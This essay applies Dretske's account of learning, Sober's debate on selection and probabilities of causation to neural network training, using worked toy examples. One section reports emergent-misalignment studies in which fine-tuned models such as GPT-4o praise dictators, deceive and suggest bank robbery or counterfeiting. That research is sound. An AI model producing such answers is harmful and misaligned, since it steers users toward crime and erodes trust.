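After the first three photographs, the network responds to a bare field exactly as it responds to a cow on a beach. The unit that indicates cows has gained no more control over the output than the unit that indicates grass, and for the same reason. Nothing in the network's history so far favors "because it represents a cow" over "because it represents grass" as an explanation of its answers, though an observer who had only seen it deal with cows on grass might give the first explanation. The fourth photograph lowers the grass unit's weight to 0.226 and leaves the cow unit's weight unchanged, so cows then influence the answer more than grass does.

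## Whether history explains single outputs or only dispositions

After training on three photographs of cows on grass, the network in the last example answers "yes" to a bare field with probability 0.720. Its training explains that probability. It is less clear that its training explains why a particular random draw gives "yes", since the training would have been the same if the draw had given "no".

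Dretske's critics raised the same worry about the rat. Learning explains why states of type C cause movements of type M, and so why the rat tends to press the bar when the light is on. On their view, it doesn't explain why the rat pressed the bar at ten past three on Tuesday, because the rat had already learned everything it knew by five past three, when it was sitting still. They conclude that structuring causes explain only dispositions, and that individual events need another explanation.

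Slors (2019), in *Two Distinctions That Help to Chart the Interplay Between Conscious and Unconscious*, accepts part of this. The direct effect of wiring a switch to a bulb is an if-then relation, in which the bulb lights if someone flips the switch. In his human example, a driver decides after an expensive traffic fine to brake at yellow lights from then on. The decision causes no braking at the time, but it disposes the driver to brake on seeing a yellow light, perhaps without thinking. Slors still regards the later braking as an indirect effect of the decision.

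Ludwig likewise counts both the electrician's work and the drop in temperature among the causes of the heater's coming on. So the objection is wrong if it means that structuring causes play no part in single events. It is right that the rat's training doesn't explain why the rat pressed the bar at ten past three rather than five past, but the training does help explain why the rat pressed the bar rather than grooming itself when the light came on at ten past three.

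Some critics wanted the content of a belief to play a causal role each time the belief produces a movement, but Dretske had explained only why that type of belief produces that type of movement. In 2003 the philosopher Carrie Figdor tried to fill the gap using Dretske's own view that pressing the bar is more than the movement of the paw. Figdor argued that this nonreductive view extends to mental states, and that content can then play a causal role in each particular case.

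Anthropic's spider experiment suggests how far such an extension could go in a network. If we count the wider event, in which words about webs produced the "spider" pattern, as the cause of Claude's answer, then the cause includes a connection with spiders, and content helps explain that single output. But the later layers respond only to the pattern, so a critic can still say that the narrower event, the occurrence of the pattern, alone causes the answer.

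### One belief, many acts

Ludwig's objection from what he calls the plasticity of behavior applies even if a learned link can explain single presses of a bar. Suppose you believe that someone has insulted you. If you are timid, you may do nothing. If you are short-tempered, you may return the insult, hit the person, or plan to embarrass them in public. What you do depends on your other beliefs, desires, habits and mood, which keep changing, so the list of possible acts has no end. Dretske explains why C causes M by the learning that linked C to M. If C later causes a new movement, that learning seems irrelevant to it.

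Describing the acts more broadly doesn't help. Ludwig points out that the only description sure to cover them all is "whatever a belief with this content causes", and learning can't have recruited C to cause that, because the description assumes that C already has its content.

Ludwig also considers a better reply on Dretske's behalf, that learning might recruit C for a role in which it causes different movements in combination with different other states. He doubts that reinforcement could do this. Food strengthens the link between a state and the movement that earned the food, whatever the state indicates about the outside world, but the role depends on what C and all the other states are about. He finds it unclear that any other kind of learning could do it either.

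A network's training partly explains its single outputs. One example is a network with two input units, one active when someone has insulted you and the other when you feel timid. Its output is the probability that you answer back. We train it on three examples with only the insult unit active and the answer "yes", and on three with only the timidity unit active and the answer "no". The weights end at 1.171 and −1.171. The probability of answering back is then 0.763 after an insult alone, but 0.500 if you also feel timid, because the two weights cancel out.

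No training example combined an insult with timidity, so the response is new. Two separate pieces of learning explain it, and neither linked the insult unit to one fixed result. Induction heads similarly handle pairs of words that never occurred together in training. So a learning history can explain new outputs without including training on each one. This doesn't fully answer Ludwig, since the updates depend on which units were active and on the correct answers, not on what the units were about.

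### How often training was necessary

We can quantify the claim that training explains a single output. In the one-weight network, training raised the output for x = 1 from 0.500 to 0.763. Suppose the program again answers "yes" when a random number between 0 and 1 is below the network's output, and it has just answered "yes" using the trained network. Would it have answered "yes" without the training?

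Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity as the probability that an effect would not have occurred without a certain cause, given that both did occur. Epidemiologists and courts want to know the same thing when someone falls ill after exposure to a chemical. Under two assumptions, the formula is:

probability of necessity = (chance with the cause − chance without it) / chance with the cause

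For the network this gives (0.763 − 0.500) / 0.763, or about 0.34. If the trained network were given the same input a thousand times, it would answer "yes" about 763 times. About 500 of those answers would have been "yes" without training, so the other 263, or about 34 percent, depended on training.

One assumption is that nothing else affects both whether the cause is present and whether the effect occurs. That is safe here, because we decide which network to run. The other, which Tian and Pearl call monotonicity, is that the cause never prevents the effect. Here, this means training never turns a "yes" into a "no". The program satisfies this assumption. If the random number is 0.31, both the trained and the untrained network answer "yes". If it is 0.62, only the trained one does. If it is 0.90, neither does.

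A different program could break this assumption without changing either probability. Suppose that, before training, it answered "yes" when the random number was above 0.5 instead of below, which would still happen half the time. The trained and untrained networks would then both answer "yes" only when the number was between 0.500 and 0.763. Training would be necessary for every "yes" on a number below 0.500, or about 66 percent of the trained network's "yes" answers. Tian and Pearl prove that, without the assumption, the two probabilities only bound the probability of necessity, here between 0.34 and 0.66.

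The figure of 0.34 is how confident we should be that training was necessary for a particular "yes" when we don't know the program's random number. It does not mean that training contributed 34 percent of that "yes". If the program saved the number, we can look it up, and training was necessary if it was 0.62 but not if it was 0.31. Tian and Pearl mention that courts have often asked whether an exposure more than doubled the risk, because the probability of necessity must then be above one half. Training raised the chance of "yes" by a factor of only 1.53, so with this program the answer would more likely than not have been "yes" without training.

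The result also depends on which part of the history we imagine away.

| Change to the history | Chance of "yes" after the change | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|
| No training at all | 0.500 | 0.34 |
| Third answer "no" instead of "yes" | 0.543 | 0.29 |
| Third example left out | 0.706 | 0.07 |

With two possible answers, an untrained network gives the trained network's answer half the time by chance. With 50,000 possible tokens, an untrained language model would rarely do so. If a model gives "sugar" a probability of 0.6 after training and 1 in 50,000 before, the probability that training as a whole was necessary for a given "sugar" is above 0.9999. The probability that a single training sentence about coffee was necessary would usually be close to zero. Methods that estimate such effects can score either one output or an average over many.

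### Replaying the same draw

A language model draws each token at random, so finding out what it would have written requires holding those draws fixed. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) developed a way to do this in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*. A language model normally gives every token a score, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws from them. Instead, a program can add a separate random number to each score and choose the token with the highest total. If the random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, this chooses each token with exactly its original probability. Because these numbers contain all the randomness, one can save them and use them again with a different model.

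Usually nobody has saved the random numbers used to generate a text, so Ravfogel and colleagues wrote an algorithm that takes the finished text and draws random numbers that could have produced it. They then run an altered model with those numbers to find out what it would have written in the same circumstances. In a network with only two possible answers, the method satisfies the no-prevention assumption and gives 0.34 again.

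They tried it on GPT2-XL, a language model whose weights they had edited to place the Louvre in Rome. The original model had produced 75 sentences that mentioned both the Louvre and Paris. When they replayed the same random numbers through the edited model, 54.6 percent of the new sentences put the Louvre in Rome, and 45.4 percent still mentioned Paris.

They also compared the language model Llama 3 with a version trained further to follow instructions. Llama 3 described Ahmed Hosny as a weightlifter, and the further-trained version, using the same random numbers, described him as a squash player. This comparison gives a claim about how training would have changed one particular sentence, and the objection held that no such claim could be drawn from history.

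However, the claim depends on the sampling method. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that other ways of using random numbers would give the same probabilities but different replayed texts, and they defend their choice partly by its long use in decision-making research. So we can't be certain what a real model would have written without knowing how its program turned random numbers into tokens.

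Replaying also shows that what made a difference to an output depends on how we describe that output. Because each token becomes input for the next, small changes accumulate. One of the original Louvre sentences went on to mention an eerie black circle, and its counterpart about Rome ended with a damaged silver sculpture. Nearly any change to a model's training, even swapping the order of two unrelated documents, could probably alter the exact wording of a long answer. Far fewer changes would stop the model from placing the Louvre in Paris. Asking why a model said "Paris" is therefore more useful than asking why it wrote exactly these forty words, because almost everything in its history affected those words, and listing all of it would explain little.

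### Early text in a prompt

The same replaying works when the weights stay fixed and the prompt changes. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses it to produce versions of a student's essay that would have earned a different score. But a prompt is sometimes more than a triggering cause.

Suppose a user begins a conversation with "Answer in French" and, an hour later, asks for the capital of Italy. The question triggers the answer. The instruction is a structuring cause of the French answer because it affects how the model responds to the question, much as the driver's decision affects what happens at a yellow light. But the instruction was also a trigger when it arrived, since it set off activations and perhaps a reply. As Ludwig says, an event is a structuring cause only relative to a particular effect.

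*Learning without training* (2025) gives a mathematical version of this idea. It proves that, for a certain kind of layer, processing a token with earlier text in the prompt gives exactly the same output as processing it without that text but with different weights. No computer ever calculates the different weights, and the real weights don't change. A small example shows where the equivalence comes from. Suppose earlier text adds an amount a to the input x before the one-weight network multiplies it by w. Then:

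w × (x + a) = (w + w × a / x) × x

With w = 1.171, x = 1 and a = 0.5, both sides of the equation equal about 1.757, and the output rises from 0.763 to 0.853. Without the earlier text, a network with a weight of 1.757 would give the same output. In *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Innocenti and Achour (2025) extended the proof from the last token and the first block of layers to every token and later blocks, and checked it on simple prediction tasks.

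No single retrained network matches the effect of the earlier text, because the equivalent weight depends on x and is 1.464 when x is 2 instead of 1. The text's effect also ends with the conversation, while training affects every conversation. But the comparison with training is still an answer to the objection that structuring causes explain only dispositions. "Answer in French" explains both the model's tendency to use French in this conversation and why this particular answer is in French. Training explains a single answer in the same way, by affecting what the model does with the question.

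Hilbert's *Content, intention, and explanation* raises a further problem about series of acts. Some steps in a series make sense only if the agent will reach the goal, as when someone buys a ticket on Monday for a train on Friday. In what Hilbert calls chaining, the fit between an organism and its environment makes the steps coherent, but he argues that not every coherent series works this way. A language model's text is at least partly chaining, since each token it writes helps set up the next. Its training explains how it responds at each step, but what it responds to depends largely on the words it has already written.

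### From bad car advice to robbing a bank

In a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues, training a model in one area changed single answers in others. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further, on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found such answers in 20 percent of samples on eight selected questions and in 6 percent on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same flawed code as material for a security course.

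In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI repeated the experiment with advice on health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions with correct answers, obviously wrong answers and subtly wrong ones, and they tested the fine-tuned models on 44 unrelated prompts. Wrong answers led to broad misalignment in every subject, while correct answers did not. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting to a user who needed money quickly.

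*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that misaligned answers rose from 0.0 to 40.7 percent after Llama-3.3-70B was fine-tuned on risky financial advice. If the earlier rate really was zero, each misaligned answer needed the fine-tuning, so the probability of necessity is 1. This holds even without the no-prevention assumption, because there were no misaligned answers for the training to prevent. But the fine-tuning did not guarantee a misaligned answer, since nearly 60 percent of answers were still not misaligned.

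Other kinds of bad answer are common before any fine-tuning. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues measured eight kinds of misbehavior in eight models before and after fine-tuning on each of 13 datasets. They divided the rise in the rate of misbehavior by the most it could have risen. This measure has the same form as Tian and Pearl's probability of sufficiency, the chance that a cause would produce an effect in a case where both were absent. For deception in Google's Gemma-4-31B, the measure averaged 0.425, but the models' rates of deception before fine-tuning ranged from 0.46 to 0.70.

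If Gemma's rate was at the bottom of that range, the fine-tuned model's rate would be about 0.69 and the probability of necessity about 0.33. At the top of the range, the figures would be about 0.83 and 0.15. So most of the fine-tuned model's deceptive answers would probably have been deceptive without the fine-tuning, whereas the suggestion to rob a bank is hard to explain without it.

It is harder to say which feature of the fine-tuning mattered. The security-course control suggests that the apparent intention behind the flawed code made the difference. Nadaf did not find this pattern in the answers of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. It gave misaligned answers in 1.8 to 5.2 percent of cases after fine-tuning on flawed code, and in 4.5 to 8.0 percent after fine-tuning on the same code with an educational purpose. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026)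 reports rates of misaligned answers of 5.88 percent after fine-tuning on harmless aesthetic preferences and 4.52 percent after fine-tuning on toilet humor, about the same as an earlier study found with flawed code.

Superficial features of the data can mislead researchers too. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 harmless examples were enough to reverse the misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a similarly quick recovery that was largely a by-product of differences in the length of the training responses. When the researchers evened out the lengths, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. These results show that the explanation "because it learned from flawed code" may pick out the wrong feature of the training data, but they don't show that the fine-tuning made no difference to a given answer.

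Earlier training also matters. Wang and colleagues found a feature they called the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the source of similar features in four other models and found recurring stories about villains and domination. So a model that proposes a bank robbery after being fine-tuned on car maintenance may be drawing on fiction from its earlier training.

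Nadaf tested this idea by finding the pattern before any fine-tuning. He gave Qwen the same responses under two instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious, and recorded how the activations differed. Removing this pattern throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing a random pattern of the same size left them at 27.5 percent. Adding Nadaf's pattern to the model before fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 percent of the time. Removing the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice, so Nadaf may have eliminated the model's ability to play a bad character.

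This resembles recruitment because a pattern already present in the models gained control over their answers. It also helps answer Ludwig's point about new acts. Nobody taught the models to suggest bank robberies in reply to requests for money, but fine-tuning strengthened a pattern that already had many possible effects.

Which effect appears depends partly on the question. In Nadaf's tests, the rate of misaligned answers ranged from zero on some questions to nearly half on others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the activations each question produced before fine-tuning to predict how harmful the answers would be afterwards. The predictions accounted for 20 to 50 percent of the variation between questions. So part of the reason the same fine-tuned model can answer two questions very differently is how it processed them before it was trained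 on bad advice.

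## Whether training selects a network or develops it

Fine-tuning changes an existing model. A developer can also make several models, test them, and keep the best one, but choosing a model this way doesn't change how it behaves. Philosophers of biology have argued for decades about what this kind of selection explains. Dretske relied on one side of that debate when he claimed that learning, unlike evolution, explains what an individual animal does.

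### The class that reads well

The standard example comes from the philosopher Elliott Sober's *The Nature of Selection* (1984). Suppose every child in a class reads well because the school admitted only children who passed a reading test. The test explains why the class consists of good readers, but it doesn't explain why Emma, one of the children, reads well. Emma learned to read at home and would read just as well if the school had turned her away.

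Sober thought that natural selection works like the test. On his view, as Helgeson (2013) describes it in *What selection can and cannot explain*, selection can't explain why a particular organism has its traits rather than different ones.

Dretske used this point in *Explaining Behavior* to separate learning from instinct. Some moths swerve or dive when they hear a hunting bat. Bats ate most of the moths that didn't, which explains why moths of this kind are common. But one particular moth is wired to dive at the sound because it inherited certain genes and grew in a certain way. If bats had changed their cries just before this moth hatched, its internal state would no longer have indicated a bat, but it would still have made the moth dive.

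The rat in the Skinner box is different because its state C gained control over pressing during the rat's own life. So Dretske could say that what C indicated explains why this rat presses, and not merely why there are many animals like it.

### The negative view

Philosophers call Sober's claim the negative view of selection. Birch (2012), in *The Negative View of Natural Selection*, starts with a simple argument against it. Past selection for thumbs helped your ancestors reproduce, so it helps explain why you exist, and whatever explains why you exist explains why you have a thumb. But the same argument works for any other useful trait, so if an appendix once helped your ancestors survive, their appendixes would also help explain why you have a thumb.

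Sober argued that we are asking why you have a thumb rather than something else. His sweet tooth explains why a waiter brings him dessert, but not why the dessert is cake rather than ice cream. Similarly, selection can explain why an organism has offspring without explaining why the offspring have one trait rather than another.

Sober supported this with a family tree of organisms that each have one parent. An organism with trait G has two offspring, both with G, while a rival with trait B has none. If selection had favored B instead, the parent with G might have had no offspring, or it might have had the same offspring with the same trait. Neither of those two offspring would have had B in either case, so he concluded that selection doesn't explain why they have G rather than B. Joel Pust later noticed that the argument also needs the assumption that an organism could not have had a different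 parent.

Birch grants that assumption but attacks the test Sober used, on which a cause explains why one thing happened rather than another only if changing the cause would have brought about the other thing. If leaves on the line in London and a drivers' strike in Paris each keep you from reaching Paris, clearing the leaves alone would not get you there, and neither would ending the strike alone. By Sober's test, neither the leaves nor the strike explains why you are in London rather than Paris.

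Birch thinks this happens constantly in biology. The genes of a dark moth's dark parents surely help explain its color. Suppose predators kill every pale moth before it can breed. If the parents had carried the gene for paleness, this moth would not have been pale, because it would not have existed. Sober's test would therefore imply that the parents' genes are irrelevant to their offspring's color, which is absurd.

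Birch instead adopts a procedure from the philosopher Michael Strevens. We imagine the most plausible way the alternative could have come about, then look for the events that would have had to be different. In the train example, this correctly identifies the leaves and the strike. Birch argues that natural selection is likely to pass this test too.

He also has a more general reason to want an alternative to the negative view. A biologist could know everything about how a chameleon grows its sticky tongue and still wonder why the tongue is so well suited to catching insects. If selection can't explain that about an individual chameleon, it is hard to see what could.

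Some of the disagreement comes from people asking different questions. In *Organismic Traits and the Explanatory Scope of Natural Selection*, Cheng holds that defenders of selection want to explain the whole fact that an organism has a trait, while Sober's side wants to explain only one contrast within that fact. Cheng considers both aims legitimate. Cheng still thinks the negative view, that selection does not explain why individual organisms have their traits, fails in some cases, and cites symbiosis, gene transfer between organisms that are not parent and offspring, and selection among genes.

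### Keeping one network in seven

We can apply Sober's kind of selection to the one-weight network. Instead of training the network, we let a program draw w at random from the standard normal distribution, a bell curve centered on 0 in which about two thirds of draws fall between −1 and 1. The program keeps the network if its output for x = 1 is above 0.75 and deletes it otherwise. The output is above 0.75 when w is above 1.099, so about 136 out of a thousand networks survive.

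Suppose one of the survivors has w = 1.171. It is identical to the network we trained on three examples with the answer "yes", and it also outputs 0.763. The test explains why all the survivors have outputs above 0.75, but the random draw explains this one's weight. With a threshold of 0.5, about 500 networks would have survived, and this one would still have had a weight of 1.171.

When we changed all three training answers to "no", training produced a weight of −1.171 instead. If the program had kept only networks with outputs below 0.25, it would have deleted the network with w = 1.171 rather than making it lean towards "no". So the training data explain why the trained network leans towards "yes", but the test does not explain the other network's lean in the same way.

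This verdict depends on treating every draw as a new network. A programmer could instead store a single number and overwrite it with new draws until one passes, which would take about seven draws on average. We might then say that there was only one network, and that the test explains why its weight stopped at 1.171 rather than at an earlier value. The arithmetic is the same under both descriptions. Pust's assumption about parents is supposed to settle such questions for organisms, but nothing comparable settles them for a file of numbers.

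We can avoid the problem by being clear about which question we are asking. "Why does network 412 lean towards 'yes'?" is about a particular draw, and the test doesn't explain why that network leans as it does. "Why does the network in our product lean towards 'yes'?" is about whichever network the company chose. The test is a good explanation here, because without it the product would have been about as likely to contain a network that leaned towards "no".

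Dretske would have to treat the two networks with w = 1.171 differently. In the trained one, the input gained control over the output because it correlated with the answer "yes", which looks like recruitment. The other doesn't look like recruitment, since its input had this control from the start by luck, and the program kept the network because of it.

Allen and Bekoff's *Function, Natural Design, and Animal Behavior* offers a useful middle position. On their account, an effect of a trait is one of its functions if that effect helped the trait's earlier bearers survive and reproduce, but the trait is designed for that function only if selection also progressively modified it to perform better. Scratching fleas is a function of a dog's paws, but the paws are not designed for it unless they are specially adapted to it. If a company copies the network that passed and installs it on many computers,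 the copies' lean towards "yes" might have a function in this sense, since it is why the copies exist. It would not be designed, because nothing modified the weight.

### Selecting more than once

The philosopher Karen Neander replied to Sober in 1995 that natural selection is cumulative, unlike a single entrance test. Selection affects which organisms reproduce, and therefore which genes later mutations can alter. A complicated organ such as an eye is extremely unlikely to arise all at once, but much more likely to arise if each small improvement spreads before the next occurs.

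We can add a second round to our program to see the effect. It copies each surviving network once and adds a new random draw from the same bell curve to the copy's weight. It then keeps the copies with outputs above 0.9, which requires a weight above 2.197. About 29 percent of the copies pass. If the program had copied all thousand original networks without testing them first, only about 6 percent of the copies would have passed. The first test therefore makes a copy almost five times as likely to have such a high weight.

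This shows that selection can help explain how good new variants arise, as well as which ones remain. Whether it explains the weight of one particular copy is still open to dispute. Suppose a copy has a weight of 2.300 because its parent's weight was 1.171 and the random change was 1.129. Without the first test, the program would still have copied that parent, and the same random change would have given the copy the same weight. Sober could say that the test made no difference to that copy's weight.

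On Birch's approach, we ask how the copy might have ended up with a low weight instead. One plausible way is that its parent had a low weight and the program did not delete such parents, so the first test counts as part of the explanation. This answer does not apply to a network from the first round, which had no parent and whose weight depended only on the draw.

After Neander, Bence Nanay also defended the view that selection explains individuals' traits. His *Can Cumulative Selection Explain Adaptation?* sets out two arguments against that view. One is that selection only eliminates organisms, so it can't account for the traits of those that remain. The other is that selection happens to populations, whereas adaptations belong to individuals. Helgeson replies that Nanay doesn't address Sober's question, which was why the same individual doesn't have different traits.

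If Neander or Birch is right, Dretske can't draw a sharp line between learning and evolution, and what internal states indicated in an animal's ancestors might also explain its instinctive behavior. He can still claim that learning explains an individual's behavior, because this doesn't depend on evolution failing to explain that behavior.

### Where developers select and where they develop

Gradient descent, the standard training method, is development in Dretske's sense because it repeatedly adjusts one set of weights to lower the loss.

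Developers also select among versions of a model. They may train several that differ in their settings or data, or only in their random seed, a number that determines the starting weights and the order of the data. During a single run, they save snapshots of the weights, called checkpoints, and may release an earlier one because it does better on new examples than the last one.

Suppose we give a thousand one-weight networks random starting weights from the bell curve, train each on the three "yes" examples, and keep those with outputs above 0.75. About 56 percent pass, compared with 14 percent without training. The updates only raise the weight, so every network that would have passed untrained also passes after training. About a quarter of the networks that pass (14 out of 56) therefore had starting weights high enough to pass without training, while the rest needed it. A developer who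 saw only the final outputs could not tell the two groups apart.

Choosing a checkpoint selects among stages of one network's development. Our original run passed through weights of 0, 0.500, 0.878 and 1.171. If we wanted an output close to 0.7, we would keep the third checkpoint, which gives 0.706. Our choice would explain why the network people use gives 0.706 rather than the fourth checkpoint's 0.763, while the first two training examples would explain why a network with that output was available.

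Reinforcement learning mixes selection and development within a single model. The model produces many outputs, a person or program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of output more probable. In a simple version, our network answers "yes" or "no" at random according to its current probability, and we give 1 point for "yes" and 0 for "no". With answers again counted as 1 and 0, the update is:

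new w = old w + score × (answer − output) × x

| Answer drawn | Score | w before | w after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| "Yes" | 1 | 0.000 | 0.500 |
| "No" | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| "Yes" | 1 | 0.500 | 0.878 |
| "Yes" | 1 | 0.878 | 1.171 |

The final weight is the same as after ordinary training, but nobody gave the network the right answer. The scores selected among its outputs, and the successful outputs changed the weight. This is also cumulative selection in Neander's sense, since the first successful "yes" raised the chance of another from 0.500 to 0.622. Chance also shaped the training history. If all five draws had been "no", which has a probability of 1 in 32, the weight would have stayed at 0.

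Dretske's rat learned in much the same way, with food in place of the score. So learning can involve selection, and what matters for Dretske's purposes is what gets selected. The same rat remained throughout, and it changed as its unsuccessful movements disappeared. But Sober's school sent the poor readers away, and its test taught the good ones nothing.

Some developers use scores only to choose among outputs. They might have a model write ten answers to a question, then show the user the highest-scoring one. The weights don't change, so the scoring explains why the user saw that answer but not why the model was able to write it.

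### Fitting the data by guessing

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) trained networks with several methods that don't use gradients. One of them, guess-and-check, replaces gradient descent with pure selection. The program draws all of a network's weights at random, checks whether the network gets every training example right, and starts again if it doesn't. The training data determine only whether a network is kept and never alter its weights.

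A network trained on a few examples usually has enough weights to fit them in many ways, some of which work badly on new examples. Chiang and colleagues found that, with small training sets, their methods without gradients did about as well on new examples as stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual form of training, which uses a few examples at a time. This counts against a view many researchers held, that networks generalize, or do well on new examples, because gradient descent tends to find the good solutions.

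Their explanation, which researchers call the volume hypothesis, was that most weight settings that fit the training data also generalize well, so almost any method that finds a fit will probably find a good one. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that even if each good solution takes up little of the space, a large number of them could together take up more of it than the bad ones. If the hypothesis is right, how well networks generalize depends much less on the step-by-step path of training than on the network's design and the training data.

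Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and found a flaw in it. They used 16 images of handwritten zeros and sevens. Researchers can only use guess-and-check on very small tasks, because random coin tosses would label even these 16 images correctly only about once in 65,000 tries. For each method, they collected 2,000 small image-recognition networks that got every training image right.

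| Method | Average accuracy on new images |
|---|---|
| Guess-and-check | 82.8% |
| SGD, starting weights as in the 2023 study | 83.6% |
| SGD, starting weights scaled in a standard way | 96.3% |

The starting weights in the 2023 study were so large that a network's loss was already very low once it had all the images right. The remaining corrections were tiny, so training in effect stopped early. The scale of the weights doesn't affect guess-and-check, because multiplying all the weights in a layer of these networks by the same positive number doesn't change which answer they give. On this task, gradual training added more than 13 percentage points to what selection achieved alone, and Peleg and Hein conclude that networks as good as the trained ones are only a small part of the networks that fit the data.

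Adding units to each layer improved the networks trained with SGD but made little difference to the random ones, which suggests that the benefit comes from SGD. Adding layers made both kinds worse to a similar extent.

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified problem in which a network has to reconstruct a table of numbers from a limited set of measurements. They proved that, for certain types of network, guess-and-check gets worse as the layers get wider, until it does no better than a random draw that ignores the training data. Other researchers had already proved that gradient descent does well on this problem, so networks need it in at least some cases. However, Alexander and colleagues also proved that, in the simplest networks of this type, guess-and-check improves with more layers until it is perfect.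 This differs from what Peleg and Hein observed, though Alexander and colleagues note that Peleg and Hein were cautious about that result.

In the latest study, *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) offer a way to reconcile some of the findings. They noticed that experiments for and against the hypothesis had used training sets of different sizes, so they tested sizes in between. Their statistical method estimates how many weight settings reach each combination of training and test accuracy, which avoids having to draw random settings until one fits the training data. Across several kinds of network and several datasets, the advantage of gradient descent over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew.

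This result favors the volume hypothesis for larger training sets, though Pakman and colleagues studied binary networks, which are much simpler than language models. Even if the result holds generally, it concerns average performance, and two equally accurate networks can classify a particular image differently. If guess-and-check produced one of them, the training images explain why the program kept it, but the random draw explains why it classifies an untidy seven as a zero. For a network trained by gradient descent, we can ask which training images moved its weights toward that mistake.

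### The same data, different networks

Gradient descent also starts from random weights, so the results of training depend partly on luck. Suppose we train two one-weight networks on the same three "yes" examples, one starting from w = −1 and the other from w = 1.

| Starting weight | Output before training | Weight after training | Output after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.269 | 0.724 | 0.673 |
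| 1 | 0.731 | 1.673 | 0.842 |

Training moved both networks towards "yes" and reduced the gap between their outputs from 0.462 to 0.168. The examples explain why both networks now favor "yes". The remaining difference between them comes entirely from where they started.

In large networks, the seed can affect much more than the exact probabilities. Biderman and colleagues cite work showing that even high-level findings about a model can change with the seed. When an ability is just beginning to appear in training, models that differ only by chance can fall into separate groups that generalize differently. Other studies have linked these groups to different regions of weight space and different internal mechanisms. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers train to break another network's activations into interpretable features, can also find different features when they start from different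 random weights.

Biderman and colleagues conclude that researchers need to decide which kinds of variation their explanations should cover. Researchers who average over seeds treat the peculiarities of each model as noise. That is reasonable for explaining what a type of training usually produces, but not for explaining why one released model behaves oddly, since the average may leave out that oddity. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, accordingly treat each training run as a draw from a distribution of possible models, and estimate how removing training examples would change that distribution.

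The seed also limits what we can say about a model that a developer chose from several. Suppose a company trains ten models on the same data, three learn a general rule while seven rely on a shortcut, and the company releases one of the three. The data explain how a model could learn the rule, and the company's tests explain why customers got a model that had learned it. Neither explains why this model learned the rule when seven others did not. To explain that, we would have to compare the runs and find where they diverged.

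## How training-data attribution asks the historical question

Researchers in training-data attribution also compare training runs, but usually a real run with a hypothetical one that used different data. They estimate how the model's behavior would differ. If training is the structuring cause of what a network does, they are trying to measure how much each part of that cause contributed.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, asked "how can we explain where the model came from?" They made the question precise by asking what the model would have predicted if one training example had been missing or slightly different. For a small network, we can find out by retraining it with that change.

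### Leaving one example out

In leave-one-out retraining, a researcher removes one example, repeats the training with everything else unchanged, and compares the two models. Write φ for the behavior of interest, such as the probability of a certain answer. Then:

effect of example z on φ = φ after training on all the data − φ after training on all the data except z

The one-weight network ended with an output of 0.763 after three identical "yes" examples. If we drop any one of them, the weight ends at 0.878 and the output is 0.706.

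| Examples kept | Final weight | Output for x = 1 | Fall from 0.763 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.171 | 0.763 | none |
| 2 | 0.878 | 0.706 | 0.057 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.622 | 0.141 |
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.263 |

Each example scores 0.057 by this measure, so the three scores sum to 0.171, but removing all three examples lowers the output by 0.263. The sum is smaller because the examples partly substitute for one another. If one is missing, the network's output is further from 1 when it trains on the later ones, so they produce larger corrections.

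The mismatch grows with more examples. Twenty "yes" examples raise the output from 0.5 to about 0.95, but leaving out any one of them lowers it by less than 0.01. Someone who knew only the leave-one-out effects might conclude that no training example much affected the network's answer.

We could instead give each example credit for what it added when it arrived. These amounts (0.122, 0.084 and 0.057) sum to 0.263, but three identical examples get unequal credit. The Shapley value, which some attribution researchers borrow from game theory, averages an example's contribution over every order in which the examples could have arrived, so each of the three gets 0.088. This divides the total fairly, but an example's share no longer predicts the effect of dropping it.

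### Influence functions

Retraining a large model once for each of its training examples would take far too much compute. An influence function estimates a training example's effect on the model without retraining, by considering a small change in that example's weight in the training loss.

Suppose training has found the weights that make the average loss over n examples as low as possible. At that minimum, the slope of the average loss is zero in every direction. Now add ε times the loss on example z, where ε is a very small number. The minimum moves a little, by an amount Δ, and at the new minimum the slopes must again cancel:

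slope of the average loss + ε × (slope of the loss on z) = 0

The slope of the average loss was zero before the move, so after it the slope is about H × Δ. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that records how fast the slope changes as the weights change. Solving for Δ gives:

Δ = −ε × H⁻¹ × grad L(z)

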